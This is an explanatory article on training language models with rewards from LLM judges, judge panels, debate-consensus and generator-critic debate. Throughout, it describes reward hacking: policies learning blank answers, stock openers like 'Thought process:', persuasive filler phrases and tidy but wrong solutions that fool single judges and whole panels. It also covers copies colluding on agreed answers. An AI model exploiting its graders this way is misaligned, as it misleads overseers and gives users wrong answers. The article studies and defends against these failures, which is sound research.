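# Training language models on rewards from multi-agent debate and critique, and how those rewards get gamed

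## Why replace human feedback with several models

Developers train a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude in two broad stages. First, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Then post-training teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and write code that runs. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to get a higher score.

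The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question, and each answer gets a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with new questions. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), measures how many standard deviations each reward is above or below the group's average, so a rare success changes the policy more than a common one. If one answer in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, that answer is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If seven of the eight earn 1, each of the seven is only about 0.35 above it.

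Training amplifies even rare mistakes in the scoring. The algorithm uses only the score, so a bad habit that mistakenly scores well will spread just as a good one would. The result therefore depends heavily on who or what assigns the score.

### Human feedback and its price

The reward for early chatbots came indirectly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a person would pick. The policy then trains on the reward model's predictions.

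Using models instead of people can make labelling cheaper, but the saving depends heavily on the model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that comparing two short summaries costs $0.67 with a human and $0.06 with GPT-4, at 2023 prices. For a sentiment-labelling task, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports about £0.41 per example for three crowdworkers, at most about $0.0025 for a self-hosted model, and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which removes most of the saving.

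Expert feedback is expensive. Labelling by an oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and some tasks take several hours. PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) that recruiters for AI laboratories advertise $400 an hour to attorneys. Experts cannot review every answer in a training run that scores hundreds of thousands of them.

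Spending more on human feedback would not solve the whole problem. People can do some tasks themselves, and a model can learn those by imitation. They cannot do others but can still judge the results, such as whether a simulated robot has managed a backflip. In a third group of tasks, people would miss an answer's flaws even after reading it carefully, so their feedback rewards whatever looks right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) aims to address this third group.

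### Feedback from models and from programs

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same training loop as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaces the person with a language model. Lee and colleagues gave a model a text and two summaries, asked it to reason about which was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. The model's choice matched the human one 78% of the time.

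That was good enough to train on. Human raters compared summaries from each policy with those from a baseline model trained on example summaries without reinforcement learning. They preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries 71% of the time and the RLHF policy's 73% of the time. Part of the gain came from length, since both policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and correcting for this lowered the figures to 59% and 61%. When compared directly with each other, the two policies tied both before and after the correction.

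Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. During training, a language model, called an LLM judge in this role, graded each answer from 1 to 10, and the rescaled grade was the reward. This method did at least as well as the version with a reward model. It also avoided a known weakness of reward models, which learn from the early policy's answers and become less accurate as the policy changes.

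Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces opinion with an automatic check. A program compares the policy's final answer with a known result, or runs its code against a set of tests, and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. This works very well in mathematics and programming, but most of what people ask for can't be checked by a program, such as medical advice, a summary of a long contract, or a research plan. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to write a list of criteria for each prompt and have an LLM judge check the response against them.

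RLVR can use judges too. A string-matching rule will reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, so many developers ask a language model whether the answer agrees with the reference. On VerifyBench, a public test of this skill, GPT-4o reached 94% accuracy, compared with 67% for a rule-based checker.

### Reward hacking

Even a judge that is right 94% of the time can be a poor source of reward, because training steers the policy toward the judge's errors instead of sampling them at random. This leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting those errors while real quality stalls or falls. The table below shows the typical pattern with invented numbers.

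| Training step | Average reward from the judge | Accuracy against the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 59% |
| 200 | 0.75 | 64% |
| 300 | 0.84 | 58% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 47% |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

For the first 200 steps, reward and accuracy rise together, because solving the problem is the easiest way to get the judge's approval. After that, the policy learns an easier way. By step 400 the judge approves 91% of answers but only 47% are right, so at least 44% of all answers are wrong but approved. The developer of a medical assistant would see the approval rate but not the accuracy. As Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, without ground truth (the independently known correct answers) nobody can tell that training should have stopped at step 200.

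The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and called its scores the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the proxies. Proxy reward kept climbing. Gold reward rose, peaked and fell, which they named overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning the gold reward followed

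R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant α sets how fast real quality improves at first, and β how fast errors in the proxy eat the improvement. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Every further step costs quality.

Two obvious remedies turned out to be weak. Penalising the policy for moving far from its starting point had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log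 M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, going from ten thousand to a hundred million doubles log M and raises the attainable gain by about 41%.

LLM judges show the same pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to mark which criteria each answer met, and had three stronger models re-grade the answers. Training reward rose sharply, but the stronger graders' scores soon flattened. All three rejected 39% of the criteria for which the small model had newly earned credit early in the run, and 65% by the end. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a better judge, the score was still improving when the run ended.

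### Judges that accept an empty answer

A judge's errors can make a training run collapse. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, while training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Instead of solving problems, it wrote openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct even though it had access to the reference answer.

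They then tested twelve judges on ten such empty answers, all of which a sound judge would reject, across five sets of questions. Four of the ten answers were just a blank space or a single punctuation mark.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Answer and question set in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% | blank space, AIME |
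| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", mixed subjects |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
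| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | blank space, NaturalReasoning |

Zhao and colleagues built the two judges missing from the table. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting judges accepted fewer than 1% of the empty answers on average.

In the study, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with human graders on ordinary answers about as closely as GPT-4o did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet it accepts two thirds of blank answers, a flaw that the usual check against human graders would not reveal. That check measures how well a judge grades the kinds of answers a policy gives at the start of training, but training moves the policy toward different kinds of answers.

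These judges are old, and some newer ones do better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 mathematics problems. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the same family, accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7%.

A flaw in the judge does no harm until the policy writes answers that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting policy wrote each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs that ended in exploitation, the kind with the highest product took over first. They had to plant the empty answers in the policy's earlier training; without this, the small policy never found one within 300 steps. Exploitation appeared only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer is often the only success in its group and so gets the large push described earlier.

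### Two reasons to add more models

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Reward hacking happens when training increasingly pushes the model to exploit those biases. Extra models might help in two ways.

One reason to use several judges is the hope that their errors will cancel out. Suppose three judges each get 20% of verdicts wrong, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is then wrong only when at least two of them err together, which happens 10.4% of the time. Averaging scores similarly reduces noise and any bias that differs from judge to judge, but not the errors they share. Asking one judge several times is a poor substitute, because samples from the same model are not independent opinions. When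 Zhao and colleagues had a judge write out its reasoning and took the majority of five verdicts, the share of empty answers it accepted fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the large Qwen model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the small one. They changed the reasoning and the voting together, so the voting may not have caused the rise.

The other hope is that an opponent can show the judge errors it would have missed. A weak judge reading a two-page proof may well miss a division by zero in the ninth line, but if a critic points to that line, the judge only has to check that one line. Kenton and colleagues think this approach is more likely than other remedies to keep up with stronger models, because the policy itself plays the critic, so the judge gets better help as the policy improves.

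### Debate as a way of training

The second hope goes back to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Copies of a single model play both sides and learn from the results through self-play, the method that produced superhuman Go programs.

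The proposal to train models through debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In its example, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge could not have listed all the considerations but can assess each reply, and a bad answer loses once the other side finds a decisive objection.

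The debate stays short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, far too many for anyone to count. Bob asks her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She splits that half, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both sides play perfectly, whereas the same judge reading answers without a debate can settle only problems in the smaller class NP. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. Perfect play is a large assumption, and their one experiment was modest. Two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that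 saw only six of them, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

It was unclear from the start whether the claim holds for arguments in ordinary language. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked whether it holds beyond easily checked facts, and whether people can judge fairly when the debaters are more persuasive than they are. The same doubts apply when an LLM replaces the human judge, as in the recent training experiments.

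Debate in this sense happens during training, and the trained model can then answer users' questions without an opponent. The phrase "multi-agent debate" more often refers to a different technique, which became popular with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). In that technique, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. This may well produce a better answer, but it does not change the model's weights.

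## Using a panel of judges or the agents' agreement as the reward

Several models can produce a reward without any of them arguing against the answer. Developers can average the scores of a few judges, have each judge check something different, or let copies of the policy discuss a question and then reward the answer most of them settle on. The extra models are worth using only if they catch mistakes that a single judge would miss.

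### Averaging the judges' scores

In the simplest panel, every judge scores every answer, usually against the same written criteria. The reward is the mean score, or the majority verdict if the judges only say yes or no, and training otherwise works as it would with one judge. A trick that fools only one judge therefore raises the reward less than it would if that judge were scoring alone.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared single judges with a two-judge panel as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training, and between 0.296 and 0.339 when trained against each of five judges separately. Training against the mean of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave 0.307, compared with 0.338 for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone, so adding the weaker judge made the result worse.

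Ignoring the answers that divided the judges worked better. When two judges' scores for an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale, Liu and colleagues replaced the answer's reward with its group's average, so the answer had no effect on the policy under GRPO. This removed about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347.

They also weighted each judge by its confidence. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each digit, and these probabilities give an expected rating and a variance. The judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4, while another splits it evenly between 1 and 5. The second judge has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The combined rating is therefore (4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2, or about 3.8, compared with 3.5 for a plain mean. Weighting alone reached only 0.330, but weighting and dropping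 together reached 0.364, the best result in the study.

GPT-4o-mini graded the benchmark and was also one of the two judges in that best panel, so the policy may partly have learned what that model scores highly. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge brought no such advantage, which makes this less likely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, the policy trained with the best panel scored 0.412 and the one trained with the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference of less than one question on a test of about 99.

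*EvoLM* (2026), which trains a model together with the rubrics used to grade it, reports lower scores when more judges were used. The trained model scored 69.3% with one judge and between 66.2% and 67.7% with five small judges, depending on how their verdicts were combined. One of the five also did the final grading, which may favour the single-judge run. The suggested cause is that the judges use the scale differently. If one judge gives two answers 8 and 7, and another gives them 3 and 9, the mean follows the second judge because its scores are further apart.

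Averaging also failed to prevent reward hacking in a longer run. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used as the reward the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" A small Qwen model trained this way, with itself as the evaluator, went from about 30% to over 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Much later in training, accuracy collapsed while reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the model's own verdict with those of three models from other developers. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found empty phrases that persuaded most of the evaluators.

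### Giving each evaluator a different job

A panel can also divide the work. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, describe four specialist agents. One assesses the quality of the reasoning, one looks for redundancy, one creates altered examples, and one monitors the reward statistics for signs of instability. A central program adds up their signals:

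R = α·accuracy + β·similarity + γ·format + δ·steps − η·repetition.

A program scores accuracy by comparing the final answer with the known one. The similarity score measures how close the text is to a reference answer, the format score depends on whether the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags, and the steps score rewards an organised derivation. Yang and colleagues tuned the five weights by trial and error.

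Their half-billion-parameter model scored 19.6% on GSM8K after ordinary GRPO training, 22.2% with two agents, 22.9% with three and 29.9% with four. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On RewardBench, a test of preference judgments, the four-agent version scored lower than the GRPO baseline on reasoning (0.610 against 0.659) and safety (0.527 against 0.553).

These results provide little evidence about whether specialists can replace an answer key, because the reward includes one. The model scored 0.08% before training, which suggests that the grader could not parse most of its answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning the answer format.

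A weighted sum has its own weakness, because a policy can make up for a wrong answer with points from the other criteria. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, and similarity, format and steps have 0.5 each. A wrong answer that is tidy, well organised and worded like the reference could earn 1.5, while a correct but terse answer might earn 1. Developers can avoid this by giving accuracy more weight than everything else combined, but only if they have a reliable measure of accuracy.

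### Rewarding the answer that debating copies agree on

Multi-agent debate can also supply a training target. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, with a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment. Three copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's reasoning, and answer again. The majority answer from this second round becomes the target, without any check that it is correct.

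Samanta and colleagues compared several ways of training on this target. With GRPO, the policy writes new answers and gets a reward of 1 for each one that matches the majority. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no numerical reward. It takes pairs of texts, here one that reached the majority answer and one that did not, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. DPO and a related method usually worked better than GRPO.

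On MATH, a set of competition problems, DPO raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering alone from 22.9% to 46.0%. It raised the accuracy of three copies debating from 32.8% to 59.7%.

Much of this gain might have come from majority voting without any discussion, so Samanta and colleagues also trained models on the majority answer from the first round. With DPO, the Llama model gained 3.7 points on MATH this way, compared with 17.1 in the matching debate run. But for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, the first-round majority did slightly better than debate, gaining 18.0 points compared with 16.7.

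They also used GRPO to train the debating Llama copies on true answers instead of majority answers. The copies scored 48.6% on MATH when trained on true answers and 44.8% when trained on majority answers. On GSM8K, they scored 83.2% with true answers and 84.2% with majority answers. The majority answer was a usable substitute for an answer key on these problems.

Some of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers within the 256-token limit. The share of the Qwen model's GSM8K debates that ended without a readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. But the gains persisted in tests without the limit.

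*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) used a similar target with GRPO. An answer earned 2 points for matching the consensus, up to 0.5 for format and up to 0.5 for brevity. Accuracy on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, rose by an average of 8.9 points across six models. Some scores fell, though; a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 90.7% to 88.3% on GSM8K.

With the usual debate prompts, agents often gave up a correct answer for a peer's confident but wrong one, and smaller models gave in to their peers more than 28% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues therefore required any agent that changed its answer to add a reasoning step that no agent had yet used.

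Rewarding agreement among copies of a model can only teach them what they already tend to get right. Suppose three independent copies choose between two possible answers. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and training on it reinforces the error. This is less of a problem in open-ended mathematics, where wrong answers often differ. Creative writing tasks have no single answer for the copies to converge on. Rewarding agreement also encourages the copies to collude by agreeing whether or not they are right.

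### How many votes a panel is worth

The usual argument for a panel assumes that the judges make independent mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far this is from true for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a judge was counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority.

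A short derivation turns shared mistakes into a number of votes. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The mean error of n judges then has variance

σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The mean error of m fully independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With nine judges and r = 0.375, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.375 = 4, so the panel is equivalent to 2.25 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.7.

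Kohli used this formula, which comes from survey sampling, with the average correlation across all 36 pairs of judges. That average was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. A second method that does not assume equal correlations gave 2.16. Two other sets of sentence problems gave 2.35 and 2.48, and RewardBench gave 1.99. Averaged over every possible panel of each size in the main test, the returns diminish quickly:

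| Judges in the panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| no limit | 2.56 |

The number of effective votes measures how much averaging reduces noise, so a panel with two effective votes can still be less accurate than its best member. This panel was less accurate in three of the four tests. It scored 77.7% against 84.2% for the best judge on one set of sentence problems, 88.7% against 91.2% on another, and 92.7% against 95.5% on RewardBench. On the main test the panel and the best judge were nearly equal, at 72.0% and 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% on that test. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

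Choosing judges from different developers helped surprisingly little. Pairs of judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. More sophisticated voting rules also barely helped, even when Kohli used the correct labels to weight the judges by accuracy.

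Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and 36 of the 51 that every judge got wrong were in the third on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and the judges' errors were also correlated on RewardBench, which has definite answers. In all four tests the judges chose among fixed options, so the correlation between their errors could be different when they judge long answers.

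Averaging still helps somewhat when judges' errors are correlated. Take the earlier example of three judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, but suppose that all three share one verdict on 37.5% of questions and err independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.375, and the majority is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 10.4% under full independence. The majority is still more accurate than a single judge, but its remaining errors are mostly shared ones, which a policy can learn to exploit.

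### When averaging limits the damage

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part peculiar to that judge. If the parts are independent, then for J judges

variance of the mean error = Var(shared) + Var(individual)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(individual) × (J − 1)/J.

Adding judges shrinks only the individual part of their error, and disagreement between them reveals only that part. A panel can therefore agree almost perfectly while making a large shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect that error without further assumptions. This limits the filter that Liu and colleagues used, which removes answers that fooled only one judge but keeps those that fooled both.

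They then consider a generator that writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Under standard assumptions about the errors, the expected quality lost by trusting the panel is at most

2 √(2v log K),

where v bounds the spread of the panel's mean error. Going from 2 candidates to 32 multiplies this limit by about 2.2. If the judges are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of 0.375, using five judges instead of one lowers the limit by 29%. No number of judges can lower it by more than 39%.

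Their experiment found a modest benefit. They chose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, using every possible panel drawn from five judges. Compared with the average single judge, the full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often and overestimated the quality of its choice by less. No more elaborate way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean at picking correct answers. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so these figures may not apply to stronger models.

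A panel therefore limits the damage when its judges make different errors and the search for high-scoring answers is restricted. Reinforcement learning can break both conditions because each update moves the policy toward whatever the whole panel accepts. The guarantee covers a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the judges' errors stay as well behaved as before, and Afrin and Shihab note that this condition can fail during training.

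### Training makes errors that fool the whole panel

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens to a model's errors when it trains on its own judgments. In the main experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The updated model then repeated the process.

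Zhou kept a separate answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw, and used it only to measure accuracy. The study calls this a hidden-anchor audit. On the 1,319 test questions, averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% before training to 93.8% after, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The reward was at fault, not the training method. When Zhou used the answer key to choose the preferred answers and kept everything else the same, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The new errors were short, tidy solutions with wrong arithmetic, unlike the blank answers and stock openers that fooled earlier judges.

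Judges not used in training also accepted these errors. The table shows how often each one accepted a wrong answer in the run where the panel performed best.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
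| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The panel in the last row rejects an answer if any judge does, the strictest possible rule. It still accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run and 65% on average across all three runs. Correlation between the judges' verdicts explains only part of this, because fully independent verdicts would have accepted 47% of wrong answers, the product of the three judges' individual acceptance rates. The larger problem is that training had raised each judge's error rate.

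Using the strict panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. Zhou suggests that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If so, an answer that looks right to every judge will pass under any rule that counts acceptances in its favour, whether a mean, a majority or a unanimous vote.

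### Making the judge answer first

The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to work out the problem for itself and to reject the answer if unsure. Zhou then left the proposed answer in view but required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution before comparing the two. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%. Hiding the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well.

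A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. This limit doesn't apply to a judge that reads the answer first, because reading the answer can bias its own solution.

The method also worked during training, where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This stopped the policy from learning to fool the judge, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

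The effect might be smaller outside this study. Zhou suppressed the policy's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy near 20% and leave plenty of wrong answers to exploit. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was far smaller, at 8.6 points, when the model could reason normally and started at 84% accuracy. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, only three of five runs showed the inflation. The drop from 0.719 to 0.012 was measured on only 128 questions.

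GSM8K was also an easy test of the remedy, because its answers are single numbers, which a program can compare exactly, and the judge could solve 93% of the problems unaided. The judge could therefore check solutions against its own mostly correct answers. On programming problems, where Zhou picked the highest-rated of 16 solutions without any training, answering first reduced the overstatement for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the overstatement from 59 points to 64. Answering first is therefore least useful when the policy can do things that its judge cannot, which is the case debate is meant for.

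### When a panel is worth its cost

A training run that scores 500,000 answers needs 500,000 judgments with one judge and 4.5 million with nine. Going from five judges to nine requires 80% more judgments but adds only 0.22 effective votes by Kohli's measure. A developer who has a few hundred answers with trusted labels should first use them to find the best single judge. In Liu and colleagues' study, the choice of judge alone changed the result by 0.043, while the best panel improved on the best judge by 0.025.

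A small panel makes more sense when nobody knows which judge is best. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends three or four models from different families for choosing among answers when there are no labels. The panel may not beat its strongest member, but it protects against relying on a poor one, and a split vote shows which answers need checking. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems, since the models may share a misconception.

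It may also be possible to run the panel only once, to produce training data for a single judge that replaces it. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded several strong models discussing which of two answers was better, kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the correct verdict, and trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on them. It reached 74.5% on JudgeBench, a difficult test for judges, while the best of the larger models they compared it with reached 67.1%. But JudgeBench is a fixed set of answers, so this result does not show how accurate the judge would remain when used as a reward.

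A few known answers may do more to prevent collapse than extra judges. Rentschler and Roberts' training run collapsed whether they used one evaluator or four. When they instead showed the single evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the training questions, accuracy declined only slightly, and at 10% it remained stable.

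## Setting up a debate between a generator and a critic

A panel of judges offers little protection when they share the same weaknesses. In debate training, the generator answers a question, the critic argues about that answer, and a single judge reads both before deciding.

In the original game proposed by Irving and colleagues, both players answered the question, but in recent experiments usually only one does. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that they dropped the two-answer version early because the players have no reason to engage with each other if the judge scores only their final answers.

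### One training step

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the procedure below in August 2026. They trained a policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with its weights kept fixed. The judge can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it, so a weaker model ends up grading a stronger one. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

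For each question:

1. The generator reasons privately, then writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the question and the visible solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.
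5. The training algorithm makes high-scoring solutions and critiques more likely.

If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic also loses points for exceeding a word limit, which Kenton and colleagues set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs to stop critics from winning through sheer length. The penalty grows in proportion to the excess:

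critic's reward = 1 − r − λ × max(0, words − limit).

Suppose the limit is 100 words, the critique has 130, and λ is 0.002 (an invented rate). The penalty is 30 × 0.002 = 0.06, so the critic gets 0.19 instead of 0.25. The generator still gets 0.75. If a player's private reasoning is not in the required format, its total reward is −1.

Before penalties, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each would make it zero-sum without changing either player's best move. The theoretical paper *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses the same rule, where the first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts and the second player's is 1 minus that probability.

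The share r estimates this probability, and eight verdicts make the estimate less noisy than one. If the judge would accept a solution 75% of the time, a reward based on one verdict has a standard deviation of 0.43, and the average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.15. But averaging doesn't correct errors the judge makes consistently.

Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language and to remember that the critic looks for flaws even in correct solutions. They also told it to rule only on the final answer. This can make the judge's job harder, because the answer may still be right when the critic exposes a bad step, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out.

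### Why a critic changes what the generator learns

Suppose the generator writes two solutions to the same problem. One is correct but clumsy, and the other is tidy but has an arithmetic error in the middle.

| Solution | Judge's score without a critic | Judge's score after the best critique |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.4 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

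Without a critic, the judge scores the wrong solution higher, so training would make solutions like it more common. With a critic, the wrong solution's score drops to 0.4 because the critic can point to the line with the error. The correct solution has no such line, and complaints about its style lower its score by only 0.1, so training now favours it.

In general, the generator is looking for

max over answers a of [ min over critiques c of J(a, c) ],

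where J(a, c) is the judge's score for answer a after it has read critique c. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studied this game in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), describes the solution as the answer that survives the strongest critique. This is a graded version of the two-step game in Irving and colleagues' paper, where the first player wins by finding a statement that the judge will accept whatever the second player replies.

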